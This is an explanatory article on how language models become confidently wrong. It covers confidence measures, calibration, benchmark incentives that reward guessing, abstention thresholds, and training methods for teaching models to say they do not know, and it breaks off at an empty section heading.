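# Calibrated abstention, entropy penalties and diverse decoding as ways to reduce confident errors in language models

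## What it means for a language model to be confidently wrong

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give false answers with high confidence. These errors are harder to catch than low-confidence errors, because anyone who checks only the doubtful answers will miss them. Calibrated abstention, entropy penalties and diverse decoding are three methods for reducing confident errors. Each raises uncertainty at some point between a model's training and its final answer, and each works on the probabilities the model uses to generate text.

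### Tokens, temperature and entropy

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, a program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. After "all", the token "the" has a probability of 0.77, so the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication gives the probability of a whole answer $y$ of $n$ tokens to a question $x$:

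$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for all the answer's tokens before it.

The program can pick tokens by different rules. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it would write "all" every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "that" would turn up about eight times in a hundred. A setting called temperature adjusts how adventurous the sampling is. The model first computes a raw score $z_i$, a logit, for each token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

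$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Temperature ($T$) "controls the entropy in next token probabilities" (University of Washington, *Large Language Models* lecture). At $T = 1$, the probabilities stay as the model learned them. Raising the temperature flattens them, and lowering it sharpens them until, near zero, sampling behaves like greedy decoding.

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

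$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability and greatest when every outcome is equally likely. For a longer text, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025) computes the entropy at each token and takes the average.

Take three invented questions, each with three possible answers one token long.

| Question | Right answer | Wrong answers | Entropy |
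|---|---|---|---|
| KNOWN | 0.96 | 0.03 and 0.01 | 0.19 |
| UNSURE | 0.40 | 0.35 and 0.25 | 1.08 |
| CONFIDENTLY WRONG | 0.02 | 0.97 and 0.01 | 0.15 |

The maximum entropy for three answers is 1.10, and UNSURE is close to it. Greedy decoding still gets UNSURE right, while sampling gets it wrong 60% of the time. Entropy clearly distinguishes UNSURE from the other two rows, but it doesn't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one, since CONFIDENTLY WRONG has slightly lower entropy than KNOWN. Raising the temperature to $T = 2$ lowers the probability of the false answer to CONFIDENTLY WRONG from 0.97 to 0.80 and raises that of the true answer from 0.02 to 0.12, but the false answer remains more likely at any temperature.

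### Pretraining and post-training

The probabilities come from training, which has two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, developers have the model predict the next token over a huge amount of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that the tokens that actually follow become more probable. Truth affects this process only indirectly, because the training text has no labels marking statements as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains. A model can learn spelling from many examples because spelling follows patterns, but it can't learn a stranger's birthday that way. If the date is missing from the training text, the model still has to assign probabilities to possible answers, and it usually favors dates that look right. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026)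 prove that, in a simplified setting, the rate of such errors is at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data.

A pretrained model, also called a base model, continues text but makes a poor assistant. All later training is called post-training, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from instructions paired with good responses. Preference optimisation then makes the responses that people prefer more probable than the ones they reject, and reinforcement learning rewards responses that score well, for instance on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Each step changes the weights set in pretraining, so a model can assign quite different probabilities to the possible answers to a factual question after post-training than it did before.

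### Hallucinations and confident errors

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement produced by a language model. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it did not have the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess partly because most tests give a lucky guess more credit than a response of "I don't know".

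Some researchers define hallucinations as "confident, plausible falsehoods". Hallucination and confidence are best kept separate, because a sentence can sound assured while the probabilities behind it are widely spread. A confident error is a wrong answer to which the model gives high confidence, where confidence means any number taken as the model's probability of being right. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) calls these errors "LLM delusions", and "overconfident hallucination" means much the same. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the strictest rule, counting an answer only if it is wrong and its tokens have an average probability of at least 0.95. By that rule, post-trained models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as their base versions.

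### Four measures of confidence

The definition depends on the number one uses, and researchers use at least four.

**The probability of the generated text** is the most direct measure of confidence. The product from the formula above penalises length, because each extra token multiplies it by another number below one. Huang and colleagues therefore take the geometric mean, the $n$-th root of the product. If a false answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90, the product is 0.87 and the geometric mean is 0.96, so it passes the 0.95 mark only under the geometric mean. If a model divides its probability between different wordings, such as "Darwin" and "Charles Darwin", each also looks less certain than the underlying answer is. Multiple-choice tests avoid both problems because the researcher only has to read the probability of each option's letter.

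**Agreement among samples** avoids the wording problem. A program asks the model the same question several times, sampling an answer each time, and takes the share of samples that give the most common answer as the model's confidence. Eight matching answers out of ten give a confidence of 0.8. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group the samples by meaning and compute the entropy over the groups, which they call semantic entropy. They use it to detect confabulations, which they define as arbitrary wrong answers. In an example from OpenAI, a chatbot asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation gave three different titles, all wrong and all in the same assured tone. These were confident errors when judged by tone, but no two of the answers agreed.

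Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that comparing repeated samples does not catch errors that recur. Such errors are common. When Huang and colleagues drew ten fresh samples for every confident error their post-trained models had made, the same false name came back in 68.4% of cases. CONFIDENTLY WRONG shows the same pattern, with a 74% chance at $T = 1$ that all ten samples give the same wrong answer.

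**P(True)** turns the answer into a new question. The researcher shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether that answer is correct, and reads the logits of the tokens "True" and "False". Terven and colleagues compute

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell_{\text{True}} - \ell_{\text{False}})}}$$

where $\ell$ is the logit of each token. A gap of 2 in favour of "True" gives 0.88. Because the proposed answer can come from anywhere, one can use the same procedure to score a person's answer, or another model's.

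**Confidence stated in words** is the percentage or phrase a model gives when an ordinary user asks how sure it is. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) offered seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and converted them into numbers between 0 and 1. The model generates this confidence rating as text, and the rating need not match the probabilities that produced the answer.

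For the three example questions, the table determines only the first two measures. P(True) and stated confidence come from a separate run of the model, so they could be low for CONFIDENTLY WRONG even though the answer's own probability is 0.97. Finding out whether they are would take an experiment.

### Calibration and discrimination

A useful confidence score has two properties that are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the proportion of answers that are right. With perfect calibration, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' absolute values.

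- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and share correct, weighting each bin by its size.
- The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half.

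Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score. AUROC runs the other way, and 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and each gets six right. Model A assigns a confidence of 0.60 to every answer. Model B assigns 0.99 to its right answers and 0.95 to its wrong ones.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

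Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same construction, a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy, to warn against relying on ECE alone. Model B is badly overconfident, but accepting only its answers with confidence above 0.97 yields all six correct answers and no errors. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Model A gets the better Brier score here even though its confidence does not separate them at all.

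Model B's fault is also easier to fix, because rescaling the scores without changing their order does not affect AUROC. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) rescaled the answer probabilities of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by dividing its logits by 4.1, a value they had chosen on a separate set of 1,000 questions. The rescaled probabilities had an ECE of 0.046 and an AUROC of 0.90. For Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, the rescaled probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.62, and a better scale would not have helped much.

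Even a well-calibrated model makes confident errors. If a perfectly calibrated model gives a hundred answers a confidence of 0.97, about three of them will be confidently wrong. The base version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, comes close to this. Huang and colleagues found that 97 of its 2,475 answers with an average token probability of 0.95 or more were false, or about 4%. Calibration keeps such errors as rare as the stated confidence implies. Making them rarer without giving up right answers requires better discrimination between right and wrong answers, or more knowledge.

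The four measures score differently on these tests. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. For the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B in its normal chat format, ECE was 0.11 with answer probabilities, 0.11 with P(True), 0.41 with stated percentages and 0.45 with phrases. Some of that gap may come from the set-up, in which the model rated all four options of each question, three of which are wrong. Answer probabilities must add up to one across the options, but a model can state 80% for every option. P(True) ratings don't have to add up to one either, yet they did well with this model. With the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, P(True) did worse than phrases, with an ECE of 0.65 against 0.55.

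*Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) also finds stated confidence far less well calibrated than probabilities. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Tian and colleagues in which stated confidence was the better calibrated of the two for post-trained models. Which measure is better calibrated seems to depend on the model and the test.

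Stated confidence also changes with factors unrelated to whether an answer is true. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models stated a confidence 18 percentage points higher on average when an answer appeared in the model's own turn of the conversation than when the identical answer appeared in the user's turn. The difference was 27 points when confidence was expressed in phrases and 16 when it was measured with P(True). Kumaran and colleagues compared stated confidence with rescaled answer probabilities in four models and found a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model can therefore be confident in a wrong answer by one measure and doubtful of it by another.

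### Raising uncertainty at the decision, in the distribution and in the sample

Abstention means withholding an answer, for example by replying "I don't know". *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) also uses the word for refusals of harmful requests, but those have little to do with confident errors. Calibrated abstention uses uncertainty to decide whether to answer, releasing an answer exactly when its probability of being right exceeds a threshold set by how serious an error would be. An entropy penalty makes the model's probability distribution more uncertain by adding a term to the training objective that penalizes low entropy. Diverse decoding generates text so that several different answers can appear, which makes any disagreement among them visible.

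All three methods can be compared to damping. A shock absorber takes energy out of a car's bouncing before the motion builds up, and errors in generated text can build up in a similar way. Phan (2026), in *Uncertainty Collapse in Post-Trained Language Models*, describes a model that has no reliable answer but begins "The study was published in 2019 and found". The model then computes every later probability as if the study existed, so the continuation grows more certain with no more evidence than before. Phan, an independent researcher, presents much of this account as an untested proposal, although earlier work had already documented the snowballing of early errors. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) comes closest to describing a remedy as damping when it predicts that an entropy penalty "counteracts compounding amplification", though it is about repetitive style, not false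 statements.

Raising the temperature can reduce confidence in right answers about as much as in wrong ones. A temperature of 2 lowers the probability of the wrong answer by 0.17 in CONFIDENTLY WRONG and that of the right answer by 0.18 in KNOWN.

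## Why grading rewards guessing, and when abstaining is the better choice

Models could avoid many false answers by saying "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers train and grade them gives them little reason to. They published the argument as a preprint in September 2025 and in revised form in *Nature* in April 2026. It has four premises:

1. Pretraining leaves a model with errors on facts that its training text states only once.
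2. Most benchmarks grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining.
3. Under that grading, a model always does better by guessing.
4. Developers choose models and methods by their benchmark scores, so development favors models that guess.

### Errors that pretraining leaves behind

The proof of the first premise links writing true statements to recognizing them. Imagine a test made up of single statements, half of them true ones from the training data and half false ones picked at random. The test-taker has to say whether each statement is valid. Any language model can take this test if we accept a statement whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

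$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that a statement the model writes is false, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") is the share of test statements the model misjudges, and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The term $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and the total probability the training distribution gives to those same statements.

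The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test, where each false statement appears with probability $1/(2|E|)$. If the model wrongly accepts a false statement, it must also generate that statement with probability above $1/|E|$, which is more than twice as much. If the model instead wrongly rejects true statements, some of the training distribution's probability lies below the cutoff, and a model with a small $\delta$ must put about as much there. True statements below the cutoff can together hold at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's probability, so false statements get the rest.

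For example, if the training text never mentions a person's birthday, one date is true, 364 are false, and a model with no information gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just under the cutoff of 1/364, so the model rejects every date and misjudges all the true statements, which are half the test. With $\delta = 0$, the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 0.997. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 0.997. For misspellings, which are easy to recognize, the bound permits an error rate near zero.

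To extend the analysis from one birthday to a whole training set, Kalai and colleagues estimate how much the training text leaves out, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a text contains ten statements of birthdays, of which five give Einstein's, three give a film star's, and the other two each give a different private person's. Two of the ten statements, or 20%, give a fact that appears exactly once. Turing's method therefore estimates a 20% chance that the next birthday from the same source belongs to someone the text hasn't mentioned, whose birthday the model can only guess.

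With $N$ training examples, the full bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min|E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The singleton rate, sr, is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. Ten statements are far too few for the bound to be informative. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and $\delta = 0$, the bound gives an error rate of at least 18% on birthdays. A model that memorizes every fact it has seen and guesses evenly on the rest gets close to this minimum, because it makes errors at about the singleton rate.

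Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, without prompts or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The newer proof allows the training text to contain any number of "I don't know" responses, so adding more doesn't remove the errors. The proof covers only facts that follow no pattern, and other causes can add more errors. For instance, models often invent article references, even though these usually appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

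Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models small enough to control. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts seen once (the singleton rate) rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate could stay below the singleton rate because $\delta$ also rose.

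Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small transformers on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by about 40% in one of them, T5-Small. Unlike methods that raise uncertainty, the repetition made the model more certain of what it had already learned, so it drew less often on what remained uncertain. In two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucinations.

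The "calibrated" in Kalai and Vempala's title refers to a small $\delta$, not to calibrated confidence in individual answers. A program that looks up answers in a database, does sums on a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. It would have a large $\delta$, but any confidence it reported could still be accurate. Hallucination is therefore avoidable after pretraining, as OpenAI's preprint states.

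The theorem is a better explanation of why models produce falsehoods than of why they are confident in them, since a model that gives every date a probability of 1/365 is very unsure of its answer. The remaining premises are about why a finished chatbot states such a guess at all.

### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, the expected score of an answer is $p$, its probability of being right. Abstaining always earns 0, so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score. OpenAI gives the example of guessing "September 10" for an unknown birthday, which has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point that "I don't know" cannot earn. Abstaining is never the higher-scoring choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, provided that a right answer exists.

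Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in June 2025. Nine of them, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs), graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses another model to grade responses from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors, so a hallucination can still score higher than "I don't know". More than a year later, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) lists several training methods that reward abstention but finds that evaluation "stays binary".

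A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how grading that rewards guessing affects rankings. OpenAI published results for a small GPT-5 model and the older o4-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and Kalai and colleagues later repeated the comparison.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, OpenAI's figures | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini, OpenAI's figures | 24% | 75% | 1% |
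| GPT-5 mini, rerun | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, rerun | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

In both OpenAI's figures and the rerun, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5 mini but gives about three times as many wrong answers. Even a small penalty for each wrong answer reverses the order. GPT-5 mini scores higher once the penalty exceeds 0.04 points on OpenAI's figures, or 0.08 points on the rerun. Its lower accuracy seems to come more from abstaining than from having less knowledge, since it beat o4-mini by 21.8% to 20.2% when the prompt asked for a best guess.

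The claim that development selects for guessing has less direct support. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimize benchmark scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the point to post-training, where a reward model, a network that scores responses, may favor long and confident ones. Language models that grade other models' answers also tend to prefer longer answers and miss subtle factual errors. The pressure to guess is therefore plausible, but none of these papers measures how much of a model's guessing comes from leaderboards. OpenAI released GPT-5 mini with lower SimpleQA accuracy than its predecessor, which is evidence that a developer can resist this pressure.

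### The threshold for answering

The obvious remedy is to penalize errors. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an input. The system should decline when the probability of its most likely answer falls below a threshold, and the relative penalties for errors and rejections determine that threshold.

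For a language model, let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and an error $-L$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)L$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Rearranging gives

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The reverse formula, $L = t/(1-t)$, gives the penalty for a chosen threshold. Requiring at least 75% confidence means a penalty of 3. The preprint lists 2 for this case, which doesn't match its own formula, but the *Nature* version has 3. Giving $t$ points for abstaining and nothing for an error produces the same behavior.

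Here is the rule applied to the three example questions, using the probability of the model's top answer as its confidence. The numbers are the expected scores for answering.

| Penalty $L$ | Threshold $t$ | KNOWN (0.96) | UNSURE (0.40) | CONFIDENTLY WRONG (0.97) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.92, answer | −0.20, abstain | 0.94, answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.84, answer | −1.40, abstain | 0.88, answer |
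| 9 | 0.90 | 0.60, answer | −5.00, abstain | 0.70, answer |

The rule works as intended on KNOWN. On UNSURE, it makes the model withhold an answer that happens to be right. But if the model answered 100 similar questions, it would get 60 wrong and lose a net 20 points even at $L = 1$.

The model answers CONFIDENTLY WRONG every time. At a penalty of $L = 9$, its confidence implies an expected gain of 0.70 points, but the answer is false and loses 9. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because it removes the true answer to KNOWN first. The model is slightly less confident in that answer, so it abstains on KNOWN at a penalty of 24 but keeps giving the false answer until the penalty passes 32.

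*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule gives the best trade-off only when the probability estimates are correct. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of input and tests this on remote-sensing images. A language model could similarly use a stricter threshold in subjects where it is often overconfident, but one would first have to find those subjects.

Penalties in human exams are usually milder than people assume. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) includes a standard scheme that deducts $1/(N-1)$ points for a wrong answer to a question with $N$ options. The formula then gives $t = 1/N$, the chance that a blind guess is right. Blind guessing therefore gains nothing on average, but any guess that is even slightly better than chance is still rewarded. With three options, a model would answer UNSURE only if its confidence were below 0.33.

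### Coverage, selective risk and utility

Once a model may abstain, accuracy alone no longer describes its performance. Suppose it faces $N$ questions and gets $R$ right and $W$ wrong. Three quantities cover most of what one wants to know:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{R+W}{N} \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{W}{R+W} \qquad \text{utility} = \frac{R - LW}{N}$$

Coverage is the share of questions that receive an answer, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Utility is the average score per question under the chosen penalty. They are related by

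$$\text{utility} = \text{coverage} \times \big(1 - (1+L) \times \text{selective risk}\big)$$

A program that says "I don't know" to everything has a utility of zero, so a model with negative utility is worse than useless for the given $L$. A model beats this baseline when its selective risk is below $1/(1+L)$, or $1-t$. At $L = 3$, this means that fewer than a quarter of its answers are wrong.

| | Coverage | Selective risk | Utility, $L=0$ | Utility, $L=1$ | Utility, $L=3$ |
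|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 48% | 54% | 0.22 | −0.04 | −0.56 |
| o4-mini | 99% | 76% | 0.24 | −0.51 | −2.01 |
| Always abstain | 0% | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers use OpenAI's SimpleQA figures. GPT-5 mini scores far better than o4-mini at $L = 1$, but still worse than if it had abstained on every question. Neither model was told about a penalty. But when Kalai and colleagues stated the penalty to four larger models, all of them scored below zero at $L = 3$ and $L = 9$.

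Selective risk alone is easy to game, since a model can bring it to zero by answering one easy question and declining the rest. Utility would stay near zero for that model because it answers so few questions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* points out that two models can both be right on 85% of their answers and still be very different if one abstains on 5% of questions and the other on 40%. At $L = 3$, their utilities would be 0.38 and 0.24. The paper recommends publishing utility and the abstention rate together, along with a score for expressed confidence, such as the Brier score. The Brier score can't replace utility because it is undefined for a model that never answers.

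Calculating utility requires a value for $L$, which some researchers prefer not to choose. *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) reports that El-Yaniv and Wiener found explicit cost models unsuitable because the cost of rejecting an input is often hard to quantify. They instead used a risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage as the confidence threshold is lowered. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes choosing a point on the curve either by maximizing coverage at a fixed risk or by minimizing risk at a fixed coverage.

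In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) set a target error rate in advance and had an image classifier abstain when necessary to meet it. On the ImageNet photo collection, their method guaranteed an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability, while still answering for almost 60% of the test images. An answer counted as correct if the true label was among the classifier's top five.

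Selective risk normally rises with coverage, because the model answers more questions it is less sure about. With greedy decoding, it falls across the three example questions. The model is most confident in its answer to CONFIDENTLY WRONG, which is incorrect, so selective risk is 100% at a coverage of one third. Adding KNOWN lowers it to 50%, and adding UNSURE lowers it to 33%. A few errors among the most confident answers can make selective risk high at low coverage, the part of the curve that a cautious user relies on most.

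### Other reasons for withholding an answer

Calibrated abstention means abstaining on the right questions, which a high abstention rate doesn't guarantee. *Know2Guess* (2026) tested nine open models on 1,200 questions, of which 240 had no supported answer. Qwen3-8B abstained on all 240, but it also declined too many of the questions that did have answers. Llama-3-8B answered public questions more readily but rarely abstained under the standard prompt. *Know2Guess* therefore treats a high abstention rate on the 240 questions as a result of how the benchmark is built, not as proof that a model can separate the questions it can answer from those it can't.

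It also counts safety refusals separately. A model that declines to explain how to make a poison may be able to answer correctly, so the refusal gives no information about $p$. Counting it as an abstention would make a strict content policy look like good calibration.

The rule also covers questions without a correct answer. Every possible answer has $p = 0$, so any penalty for wrong answers makes abstaining better. But the model has to notice that something is wrong with the question, which is a different skill from knowing the limits of its own memory. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) isolates that skill by removing the correct option from multiple-choice questions, then examining the questions a model had answered correctly in every earlier run. If the model now picks one of the remaining options, not knowing the original answer is an unlikely explanation.

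Hedged answers fit the scheme least well. "Probably in the autumn" is neither an abstention nor a definite date, and OpenAI's preprint calls the division of responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy". Under behavioral calibration, the preprint's broader idea, the model should give the most useful response in which it has at least confidence $t$. If a model is 30% sure of a date and 80% sure of the season, a threshold of 0.75 allows it to give the season. Such answers are harder to score because someone has to decide how much credit a season should get compared with a date.

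### Objections to the argument

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people who use chatbots rarely say how sure they want an answer to be, so tests without a stated penalty are closer to real use. They still propose open-rubric questions, which tell the model how errors and abstentions count, because these show whether a model can adjust its behavior when the stakes change. A developer could then set a default confidence threshold for each product. This would still require guessing how much an error harms the user, but right-or-wrong grading already relies on the guess that errors do no harm.

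The harm from a wrong answer also depends on the question. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does little harm, but inventing the capacity of an elevator could kill someone. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but give no numbers. Stating the threshold in each test question at least makes comparison fair. If it is hidden, a model that often abstains may score best under one penalty and a model that rarely abstains under another, whereas a model that adapts to a stated threshold can score best under all of them. Stating the threshold still doesn't account for wrong answers to the same question that differ in harm. Overstating an elevator's capacity is worse than understating it, but a single $L$ treats both errors the same.

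Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* raises a commercial objection. If ChatGPT said "I don't know" to 30% of queries, users might well leave. But the 30% figure is poorly supported, because it extrapolates from the share of rare facts in training data. Kalai and colleagues give 20% for that share only as an illustration, and people ask about famous subjects more often than obscure ones. The abstention rate also depends on the confidence threshold $t$, which a developer can lower for casual use.

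Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that hallucination follows from the transformer's architecture rather than from incentives, because a transformer continues patterns in text and has no access to the world. On their account, a high probability reflects how well a continuation fits those patterns, and no reward can turn that fit into knowledge. They add that a transformer has no mechanism for withholding output, so even an abstention is a learned pattern. Their solution is an external program that checks claims against a structured database and blocks the ones that fail.

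It is clearly right that a penalty can replace a wrong answer with no answer but can't supply the right one. The claim about withholding output is weaker, since "I don't know" is a sequence of tokens like any other, and what matters is whether the model produces it when it would otherwise be wrong. That has to be tested, and the results vary by model. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o's rescaled probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones quite well, while Gemma 3 27B's did so poorly.

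Recognizing that it can't answer a question can also be easier for a model than answering correctly. OpenAI notes that a small model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Ackermann and Emanuilov's objection is strongest for errors like CONFIDENTLY WRONG, where the model is so confident that it has no reason to abstain at any of the penalties in the table.

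## Training a model to say it does not know

Chow's rule treats a model's confidence as fixed, but training can change that confidence or the decision to answer. When developers train a model on questions with known answers, they can identify its errors even when its confidence is high. The model has no answer key for new questions, so it can abstain correctly only if its internal state differs in some way between questions it would get right and questions it would get wrong.

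Researchers have tried three kinds of training. The first shows the model examples of answering "I don't know", the second rewards it for abstaining, and the third rewards it for stating an accurate probability.

### Relabeling what the model gets wrong

Teaching a model by example to say it does not know goes back to *R-Tuning* (2023). According to *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), the developer first finds the questions that the model can't answer correctly, then replaces their answers with "I don't know" and fine-tunes the model on the resulting data.

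*R-Tuning* applied this to three early open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The tuned models were right more often on the questions they answered than the comparison models were on all questions, but that comparison favors any model that skips hard questions. The original pretrained models also did well on the questions the tuned models answered. This is better evidence, because it suggests that the tuned models mostly answered questions within their knowledge.

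Which questions get relabeled depends on how we test whether the model can answer them. Testing with a single greedy answer would leave UNSURE unchanged, while testing with a single random sample would relabel it 60% of the time. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reran R-Tuning with a far more lenient test, sampling 256 responses to each question and relabeling it only if all 256 were wrong. Under this test, a question that the model gets right 1% of the time has a 92% chance of keeping its answer, so training on these labels teaches the model to answer even when its confidence is very low.

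Even so, the tuned models abstained too much. Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three similar benchmarks. When Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, had no documents to consult, R-Tuning cut its wrong answers from 61.4% to 11.3%. Its right answers also fell, from 22.7% to 9.8%, and it abstained on the other 79%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, prompting alone gave 83.0% right answers. After R-Tuning, the model answered only 2.4% correctly and abstained on 91.3%, so it seems to have learned to say it does not know without learning when to say it.

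A developer without an answer key can instead use "I don't know" as the target for questions with high semantic entropy, meaning those where the model's sampled answers differ in meaning. This saves annotation but gives up the main advantage of training, because the labels miss confident errors that recur from sample to sample. If the developer also uses the model's own answers as training targets, training reinforces those errors.

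Relabeling can also work on single tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the probability of each correct token toward 1, even when nothing in the model supports it, and this can teach the model to state facts it doesn't have. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, propose a method called Seal, which adds a special "reject" token to the vocabulary and moves part of the target probability to it. The share moved is

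$$\alpha = \tau\left(1 - \frac{p(\text{correct token})}{\max_w p(w)}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is 0.5 in their experiments. If the correct token is already the most probable one, $\alpha$ is zero. For CONFIDENTLY WRONG, the ratio is 0.02/0.97 and $\alpha$ is 0.49, so the target becomes 0.51 for the right answer and 0.49 for rejection. An extra penalty discourages rejection wherever the model would have predicted the correct token.

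In its main tests, Seal never abstains. The decoding program can't output the reject token. It searches over eight candidate texts at a time and penalizes those in which rejection was likely. Huang, Feng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 10,000 questions drawn from Wikipedia:

| | PopQA, right | SimpleQA, right | Biographies, supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 33.2% | 9.2% | 33.1% |
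| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.3% | 8.7% | 25.0% |
| Seal | 39.0% | 9.5% | 29.8% |

Seal was clearly better than no fine-tuning only on PopQA, a set of short questions about people and things. On biographies, it repaired about half of the damage from ordinary fine-tuning, and on SimpleQA, more than 90% of its answers were still wrong. The comparison also somewhat favors Seal, because it used the eight-way search while the other models used greedy decoding.

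### Paying the model to abstain

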